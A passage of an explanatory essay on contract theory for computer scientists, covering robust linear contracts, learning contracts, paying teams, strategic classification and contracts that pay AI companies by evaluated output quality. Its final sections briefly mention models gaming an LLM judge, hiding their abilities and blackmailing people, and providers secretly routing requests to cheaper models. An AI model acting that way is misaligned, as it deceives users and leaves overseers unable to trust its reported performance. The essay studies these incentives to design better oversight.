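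Carroll proved that no other contract has a better guarantee than the best linear one. For an arbitrary contract, he plots the payment against the reward. Each action's expected reward and expected payment give a point within the area spanned by the contract's curve. The agent only chooses actions with an expected payment of at least V, so the principal's worst case is on the left edge of the area, at height V.

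Carroll then draws a straight line that touches the area at this point and otherwise lies above it. This line is itself a contract that pays the agent a share plus a constant. It never pays him less than the original, so he still gets at least V, and along the line a higher payment always comes with a higher payoff for the principal. Her guarantee is therefore at least as good as before, and a further step removes the constant. Intuitively, the principal knows only a minimum for the agent's payoff, and a fixed share is the best way to turn it into a minimum for her own.

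The theorem assumes that the principal commits to a single contract. *Randomization is Optimal in the Robust Principal-Agent Problem* (Kambhampati, 2022) proves that she can do strictly better by choosing at random between linear contracts, whenever the best single one pays the agent a positive share. Randomizing helps only if she judges the lottery by its average payoff against each possible set of actions. It then helps because a hidden action that is the worst case for one share is not the worst case for another.

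### When the principal knows only expected rewards

Dütting and Talgam-Cohen also describe a different kind of ignorance, which they say is more familiar to computer scientists. The principal knows every action, its cost c_i and its expected reward R_i, as well as the possible rewards r_j, but not the probabilities q_ij. The conference talk on *Simple vs. Optimal Contracts* (Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen, 2019) illustrates this by replacing all twelve probabilities in the website's table with question marks. The theorem is that a linear contract again gives the best guaranteed payoff, this time over all probabilities that fit the known expected rewards.

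Since the payoffs from a linear contract depend only on R_i and c_i, the 26% share brings the owner 3.87 whatever the probabilities are, as long as each R_i stays the same. Other contracts lack this guarantee. Suppose she instead pays 3.57 only if both visitors come. If medium effort never brings both and high effort does so only one time in fifteen, the agent chooses low effort. If low effort brings both visitors 13% of the time and nobody otherwise, its expected reward is still 1.3, and the owner keeps only 0.84.

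Dütting and colleagues proved the theorem by comparing several sets of probabilities, but Zuo (2026) points out a shorter argument in *Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts*. Suppose every action leads only to the lowest reward, which is 0, or to the highest. Only two payments then matter, and a straight line through them gives both parties the same payoffs as the original contract. For instance, the contract (0, 1, 2, 5) becomes equivalent to a 50% share, which brings the owner 3.6. Its guarantee can therefore be no higher than 3.6, and the 26% share does better. If the line pays something even for a reward of 0, the principal can remove this constant without changing the agent's choice. If the line slopes downwards, it gives the agent no reason to work, and the principal does at least as well by paying nothing.

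Both theorems support linear contracts, but with different shares. An owner who fears unknown actions should offer 44%, while one who knows only the expected rewards should offer 26%. If an owner offers 44% and there are no unknown actions, she gets 2.92 instead of 3.87. If she knows all the actions and probabilities, neither theorem is a reason for her to give up the 5.06 from the optimal contract.

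In 2019 Dütting and Talgam-Cohen asked whether a single result could cover both theorems. The question still seems to be open. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) states the theorems separately and notes only that their proofs have the same form. Each proof shows that, for any contract, there is a possible case in which that contract does no better than some linear contract is guaranteed to do.

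Zuo also treats the two kinds of ignorance as distinct, and extends only the theorem about expected rewards. That theorem still holds when the agent divides his effort among several tasks, although the short argument for it fails because there is no single lowest and highest outcome. Zuo also proves versions for several principals and for teams of agents.

### Learning the share by trial and error

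The 2026 introduction adds an argument about learning. A principal hires an agent in each of S rounds, knowing nothing about costs or probabilities, and sees only the outcome of each contract she tries. Her regret is how much less she earns in total than she would have with the best single contract of the permitted kind in every round. Zhu and colleagues proved in *The Sample Complexity of Online Contract Design* (2022) that with linear contracts the lowest achievable regret grows roughly as S^(2/3), whether or not the agent changes between rounds.

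Learning a share is relatively easy because overshooting slightly does little harm. If the website's owner offers 27% instead of 25.6%, the agent still makes a medium effort and she gets 3.80 instead of 3.87. If she offers 25%, he switches to low effort and she gets 0.98. In general, if rewards are at most 1, a share that is too high by ε costs her at most ε, because the agent never responds to a higher share with a less rewarding action.

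She can therefore try shares at intervals of ε, and one of them will be nearly as good as the best. She needs about 1/ε² observations of each of the roughly 1/ε shares to measure its payoff to within ε, which takes about 1/ε³ rounds in total. With S rounds, she can make ε as small as about S^(−1/3). Losing about that much in every round gives a total loss of about S^(2/3).

A general contract sets a separate payment for each outcome, and raising one of them can lead the agent to a worse action. The principal has to search in many dimensions, and fewer changes to the payments are safe. For m outcomes with a positive reward, Zhu and colleagues proved that the lowest achievable regret over S rounds lies between about S^(1−1/(m+2)) and S^(1−1/(2m+1)). For the website, where m is 3, the exponent is between 4/5 and 6/7. *Minimax-Optimal Online Contract Design with Unrestricted Bounded Contracts*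 (2026) proves that the lower figure is correct. If constants and logarithms are ignored, the average regret per round after a million rounds is 0.01 for linear contracts, 0.06 for general contracts with four outcomes and 0.52 with twenty, on a scale where the highest reward is 1.

The comparison favours linear contracts more than it should, because it measures each kind of contract against the best of its own kind. A website owner who learns the 26% share perfectly has no regret by this measure, but she earns 1.19 less in every round than she would with the optimal contract, so over enough rounds the general contract is worth learning.

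The difficulty of learning general contracts also depends on having many actions. In the proof by Zhu and colleagues, the number of actions grows exponentially with the number of outcomes. *Regret Minimization in Single-Dimensional Contract-Design with Binary Actions* (2026) proves that general contracts can be learned at the same S^(2/3) rate when there are only two actions. In that case, the principal only has to find one number, the difference between the expected payments for the two actions.

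### When the agent's costs are uncertain

In 2019, Dütting and Talgam-Cohen also asked when simple contracts guarantee a constant fraction of the optimal payoff, however many actions there are. Talgam-Cohen and her coauthors gave a partial answer in *Bayesian Analysis of Linear Contracts* (Alon, Dütting and colleagues, 2022). In their model, each action requires a known amount of effort, but only the agent knows his cost per unit of effort. The principal knows the probability distribution of that cost.

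The bad case above shows why such uncertainty helps. Every action in it leaves the principal 1 only if the costs are exactly right. If all the costs are 3% lower, the best linear contract earns her 3.97 out of a first-best of 5.72. If they are 3% higher, action 3 costs more than it yields, and she earns 1 out of a first-best of 1.66. Either way, the first-best is at most 1.7 times her linear payoff, compared with 2.8 times with the original costs.

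Alon and colleagues proved that a linear contract earns a constant fraction of the first-best as long as agents with nearly the lowest unit cost do not account for most of the welfare. If unit costs start at zero and higher ones are never more likely than lower ones, the fraction is at least a quarter. If they start above zero, it is at least a ninth, provided that agents with up to three times the lowest unit cost contribute no more than a third of the welfare. A linear contract is exactly optimal if unit costs are uniformly distributed from zero and the agents with the highest costs are not worth putting to work. Alon and colleagues advise against taking the constants too literally and consider it more important that they do not depend on the number of actions.

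A wide range of possible costs is not sufficient. If unit costs are spread evenly between 1 and 100 but only agents with costs very close to 1 are worth employing, the principal effectively faces a known cost, and the loss can again grow in proportion to n. In this model it cannot grow faster than that, whatever the distribution.

The result also depends on the agent's private information being a single number. In *Bayesian Agency* (2021), Castiglioni and colleagues let agents differ in outcome probabilities as well as costs. They found cases with only two actions in which the loss from using a linear contract grows in proportion to the number of agent types. The model of Alon and colleagues therefore answers the 2019 question for one kind of uncertainty, and more uncertainty does not always make linear contracts safer.

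## Which problems did the talks leave open, and how did AI become one of them?

In their 2019 tutorial, Dütting and Talgam-Cohen said that contracts become computationally interesting when the actions or outcomes are described implicitly, as with the website's twenty types of visitor, or when more than one agent is hired. Many of the main algorithms for teams of agents came later.

### Paying a team

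Suppose a project is worth 1 to the principal if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. Each agent either works, at cost c_i, or shirks, and the principal sees only whether the project succeeded. She promises each agent a share of the reward. Let f(S) be the chance of success when the members of team S work. Agent i's marginal contribution is the difference between f(S) and the chance of success if he alone stops working. The smallest share that makes him work is

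α_i = c_i / (marginal contribution of i)

and the principal is left with

g(S) = (1 − Σ α_i) f(S), with the sum taken over the members of S

An agent whose work makes little difference needs a large share, because he could collect almost as much by letting the others work. For example, two agents might each have a cost of 0.1 and a 0.4 chance of success when working alone.

| | Chance of success | Each agent's marginal contribution | Each agent's share | Principal's payoff |
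|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 0.4 | 0.4 | 25% | 0.3 |
| Both, if their efforts add up | 0.8 | 0.4 | 25% | 0.4 |
| Both, if their efforts overlap | 0.6 | 0.2 | 50% | 0 |

If the efforts overlap, hiring both agents still produces higher welfare than hiring one, 0.4 compared with 0.3. But the principal would have to promise them the entire reward, so she hires only one.

With n agents there are 2^n possible teams, and finding the best one is NP-hard even if the agents' efforts simply add up. When they do, a polynomial-time algorithm can get as close to the best payoff as the principal likes. In their introduction for SIGecom Exchanges, Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen report that an algorithm can also guarantee a constant fraction of the best payoff when efforts overlap, provided each agent adds less the larger the team he joins, a property called submodularity.

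The algorithm behind this result first sets a price for each agent and looks for the team with the highest chance of success minus its members' prices. With well-chosen prices, this team is at least half as likely to succeed as the optimal team. It may still be too expensive because its members duplicate each other's work, so the algorithm removes some of them. In the overlapping case above, removing one agent raises the remaining agent's marginal contribution from 0.2 to 0.4 and halves the share that agent needs.

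For submodular functions, no polynomial-time algorithm that can only look up one team's chance of success at a time gets arbitrarily close to the best payoff, unless P = NP. For a broader class called XOS, in which a team's chance of success is the highest of several additive scores, such an algorithm cannot guarantee even a constant fraction of the best payoff, and the possible loss grows at least in proportion to n^(1/6). The algorithm can guarantee a constant fraction if it can also ask which team is best at given prices, but that question may be hard to answer.

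Theorists are still extending the model, which assumes that the agents settle on the equilibrium that is best for the principal. ACM EC's *Algorithmic Contract Design for Teams* (2026), a tutorial by other researchers, covers budgets, fairness constraints and other notions of equilibrium. Talgam-Cohen's recent work includes a 2025 paper on the welfare of teams and a 2026 paper whose title, listed in ACM EC's *Main Technical Program* (2026), refers to a framework "without Demand Queries". A demand query is a question about which team is best at given prices.

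### Exams and classifiers

In her 2022 TCS+ talk, Talgam-Cohen used a problem without payments to present contracts to theorists interested in machine learning. A classifier that sorts people by features they can change gives them a reason to change those features. The 2026 introduction contains the remark that an algorithm "cannot measure without changing what it measures", and uses credit scores and university exams as examples.

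Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan had modelled this in a 2019 paper, *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* Suppose a course grade is a weighted average of an exam and homework. An hour of studying adds 2 points to each. An hour of cramming adds 3 points to the exam only, and an hour of copying adds 3 points to the homework only. If the exam has weight w, an hour of studying raises the grade by 2 points, an hour of cramming by 3w and an hour of copying by 3(1 − w). A student who wants the best grade therefore studies if w is between 1/3 and 2/3, but crams if only the exam counts.

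The weights correspond to the payments t_j in a contract, and the points each activity yields correspond to the probabilities q_ij. The rule about mixtures also carries over. A contract cannot induce an action that a mixture of other actions can replace with less effort. Similarly, if an hour of studying added only 1 point to each score, half an hour of cramming and half an hour of copying would add 1.5 to each, and no choice of weights would give a student a reason to study. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that whenever some reasonable grading rule can induce a given kind of effort, a weighted sum of the features can do so too.

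The analogy is incomplete because the teacher loses nothing by giving a high grade. She only needs to know which efforts she can induce, while a principal also needs to know how much she must pay to induce them.

*Multiagent Evaluation Mechanisms* (2020), by Talgam-Cohen, Tal Alon and three coauthors, studies a single rule that applies to many people. Suppose one student gains 5 points per hour instead of 3 from copying, and another gains 5 from cramming. The first studies only if the exam's weight is between 0.6 and 0.67, and the second only if it is between 0.33 and 0.4, so no single weight motivates both. The paper shows when a computer can find a good rule efficiently and when the problem is intractable.

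### Paying for a better language model

Talgam-Cohen's work on AI applies contracts to a more conventional case of hidden action. A hospital that sends medical notes to an AI company for summarising wants the company to use its best model. The company runs the model on its own computers and charges a fixed price per token, a small unit of text. It can save money by sending some requests to a cheaper model, and the hospital may attribute a poor summary to chance.

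*Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts* (Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen, 2024) proposes paying for the quality of the text instead. The hospital is the principal, the company is the agent, and each model the company could use is an action. An automatic evaluator scores the response, and the contract sets a payment for each score. The evaluator can run tests on code and use another language model to judge other text.

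The user can estimate from past data how often each model gets each score, but she doesn't know what the models cost to run. Saig and colleagues assume she knows only an upper limit b on how much the company can save per response by using a cheaper model. They call a contract cost-robust if it makes the company use the best model for any costs within that limit.

Suppose the user pays B when a response passes some test and nothing otherwise. The best model passes with probability TP, the true positive rate, and a cheaper model with probability FP, the false positive rate. Using the cheaper model lowers the company's expected payment by B × (TP − FP) and saves it at most b, so the user needs

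B = b / (TP − FP)

expected payment = B × TP = b / (1 − FP/TP)

If the best model passes 60% of the time, a cheaper one passes 40% of the time, and using the cheaper one saves at most 1 cent per response, the user must pay 5 cents per pass, or 3 cents per response on average. If the cheaper model passes 50% of the time, both amounts double.

The second formula has the same form as the tutorial's formula for two actions, c_2 / (1 − q_1j/q_2j), with a test in place of a single outcome. With several cheaper models, FP is the pass rate of the one most likely to pass. Any of them might save the full amount b, so the contract has to deter them all equally strongly, and only their scores matter. Saig and colleagues proved that the best cost-robust contract is therefore always the best statistical test multiplied by a constant. Choosing the test with the lowest FP/TP minimises the user's expected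 payment, while choosing the one with the lowest sum of FP and the false negative rate, 1 − TP, minimises the largest payment she might have to make.

They calculated such contracts from benchmark results for Meta's Llama 2 and CodeLlama models, which come in versions with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. The aim was to make a company use the largest version. They estimated running costs from electricity use. On two sets of programming problems, not knowing the exact costs raised the necessary payment by just under 15%. The easier set needed the more expensive contract because the smaller models did nearly as well on it as the largest one, which made them harder to tell apart.

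For conversation, they used 80 prompts from the MT-Bench benchmark, and GPT-4 scored each response from 1 to 10. The table gives their results for monotone contracts.

| Goal | Costs known | Costs unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest expected payment | $4.19 | $4.82 |
| Lowest maximum payment | $6.16 | $6.63 |

The amounts are per million tokens. Saig and colleagues give the increase in the second row as 1.7%, but it works out to 7.6% from the amounts in their table. The contract with the lowest expected payment pays $12.20 for the highest scores and nothing for the rest, so the company would be paid only about 40% of the time. The contract with the lowest maximum payment pays nothing for the lowest scores, a base rate for intermediate ones and a bonus for the highest.

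The experiment calculates what a company should do under each contract, but no company was offered one. Saig and colleagues acknowledge that real prompts are more varied than those in benchmarks. The calculation also treats each model's scores as fixed, but a company paid by score could train a cheap model to get high scores from the judge. That would be a new action, which the contract was not designed to deter.

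### Deciding when to check

Good evaluation is expensive. In *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026), the user first sees a cheap signal, such as the length of the answer, and then decides whether to pay for a closer inspection. An adaptive contract specifies which signals lead to an inspection and what the company receives in each case.

The cost of inspection can eliminate the user's gain. Suppose good work costs the agent 1 and is worth 2 to the user, bad work costs nothing and is worth nothing, and the first signal is uninformative. An inspection that shows whether the work was good costs 1. To induce good work, the user must pay 1 for the inspection and 1 to the agent, and so gains nothing, even though the first-best surplus is 1. In the standard model, a linear contract always gives the principal part of the first-best surplus whenever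 that surplus is positive.

Finding the best adaptive contract is NP-hard in general, and so is finding one that guarantees the user any constant fraction of the best payoff. The problem is tractable if there are only a few models to choose from. It is also tractable if the user wants the most expensive model, the two evaluations are independent, and better results are stronger evidence of a costlier model. In this second case, some optimal contract pays for only one combination of results.

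Saig and colleagues tested the idea on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 prompts, with GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o as the available models. The free signal was whether an answer exceeded 250 characters. The costly inspection compared the answer with one from GPT-4 Turbo. They assumed that an answer better than GPT-4 Turbo's was worth $2 to the user. The best contract inspects only short answers and pays $0.47 for those that win the comparison. It pays $0.03 for long answers without inspecting them. This contract makes the company choose GPT-4o and leaves the user $1.00 on average, 14% more than the best contract without adaptive inspection.

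Length helps here because GPT-4o mini, the cheapest of the three models, tends to write longer answers than GPT-4o. But a company could instruct GPT-4o mini to be brief, and the calculation omits that option.

A second case study used software bugs from the SWE-Bench benchmark. The user runs two tests on the company's fixes and can pay for eight more. When tests are cheap, she should run the extra ones if both initial tests succeed. When they cost more, she should run them only if both fail, and at an even higher price she should never run them.

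### The company and the model

In *Teaming Up with AI*, a chapter posted in July 2026, Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026) connect this work to AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. They say that, "perhaps surprisingly", an AI has the same incentive problems as a human worker. They describe misalignment as "one of the biggest hurdles to a future of widespread AI usage".

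The chapter makes two claims that need different evidence. The first is that contracts can discipline the company that sells a model. The company receives the payments, bears the computing costs and chooses which model to run, so it fits the principal-agent model well. Whether users get such contracts depends on the market. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen expect payment for computing to persist if companies compete mainly on performance. If a few companies dominate, only users with enough bargaining power may be able to negotiate payment by results. Such payment could also spread because customers like it. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen cite 2026 guidance from Amazon that suggests paying a recruiting agent per candidate screened and per successful hire.

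The second claim is that contracts can steer the model itself. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen propose to treat AI agents as maximising payment minus cost, although a model does not keep the money or pay for the computing. They admit that the assumption is "based to some extent on conflating AI agents with their providers", and that an AI agent's "responsiveness to incentives is less clear" than a human worker's. They defend it by saying that companies may build their own trade-offs into their models, on purpose or through training, and that there is growing evidence that models can understand and react to economic incentives.

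Their main example is Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Its creator, Boris Cherny, attributed a decline in its performance on complex tasks to two design changes. One let the model decide how long to think, and the other set its default effort to medium. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen see this as preliminary evidence that AI agents maximise monetary utility. The example is better evidence for the first claim, since Anthropic made both changes and would benefit from lower computing costs.

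Paying the company by results could still affect the model indirectly, by giving the company a reason to train it differently. That would help most where the company profits from the misbehaviour. The chapter also mentions models that blackmailed people or hid their abilities. A company may already want to prevent such behaviour but not know how, and a better contract would not provide that knowledge.

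The contract can also be treated as a metaphor for a model's training. Both interpretations appear in the discussion of *What can the principal agent literature tell us about AI* on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research. Stuart Armstrong objected that the theory assumes enforceable contracts, which institutions might not be able to guarantee with advanced AI. One reply was that the "contract" stands for people directly setting the AI's motivations, so nobody has to enforce it in court.

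This interpretation avoids the question of whether a model wants money, but specifying the right goal remains difficult. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2019), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare that difficulty to the one economists study in incomplete contracts, which do not cover every circumstance. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen cite their point that AI agents lack the common sense and shared values that help people fill the gaps.

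### Workshops, a grant and what remains open

Talgam-Cohen's work on AI alignment includes a 2024 workshop on contracts and alignment and a workshop on incentive-based alignment at EC in July 2026. She organised the second with Immorlica, Eden Saig and Alex Smolin, according to her website. Five days later, she was an invited speaker at *NExT-Game* (2026), a workshop on game theory and learning at the ICML machine learning conference in Seoul. Her abstract for *Incentivizing Quality AI with Statistical and Adaptive Contracts* is about the behaviour of AI companies. In it, she warns that payment per token might lead agents to "strategically route requests to cheaper, lower-quality models behind the scenes".

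She also has a 2026 grant from the Alignment Project of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) for "Mitigating Moral Hazard in AI Using Contracts". AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* puts the programme's total at £27 million and describes its subject as AI that follows human intent, avoids harmful side effects and remains under human control. That aim is broader than preventing a company from substituting a cheaper model, and the title of her project does not show which of the two she will pursue.

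The 2026 introduction in SIGecom Exchanges is more cautious than the chapter. Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen write that AI agents acting as both principals and agents raise challenges "only beginning to be addressed", including rationality, commitment and vast, changing sets of actions. They also list more general directions, including inspection, the design of what each party knows, deliberately ambiguous contracts and tasks in which the agent takes several actions in sequence.

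The chapter calls the rationality assumption "future-proof" because AI agents are expected to become more rational over time, but its evidence about current agents is mixed. In early experiments on dividing a budget among tasks, agents could predict which tasks needed more resources but did not reliably find the best division. AISI also lists the effect of bounded rationality on an AI's actions as an open research question.

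Commitment is already a problem in adaptive contracts. A user may promise to inspect certain answers, but by the time an answer arrives, the company has chosen its model, and she would rather save the cost of inspecting. If the company expects this, the threat of inspection no longer works. Saig and colleagues therefore also study contracts that leave the user indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting, so that her threat to inspect at random is credible.

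The tutorial's linear programs need a cost and outcome probabilities for every action. These can be listed for a company choosing among three models, but not for an agent that can produce any text or run any program. Carroll's theorem allows for unknown actions, but his linear contract pays a share of the actual reward, and the user of an AI agent often has only a noisy score.
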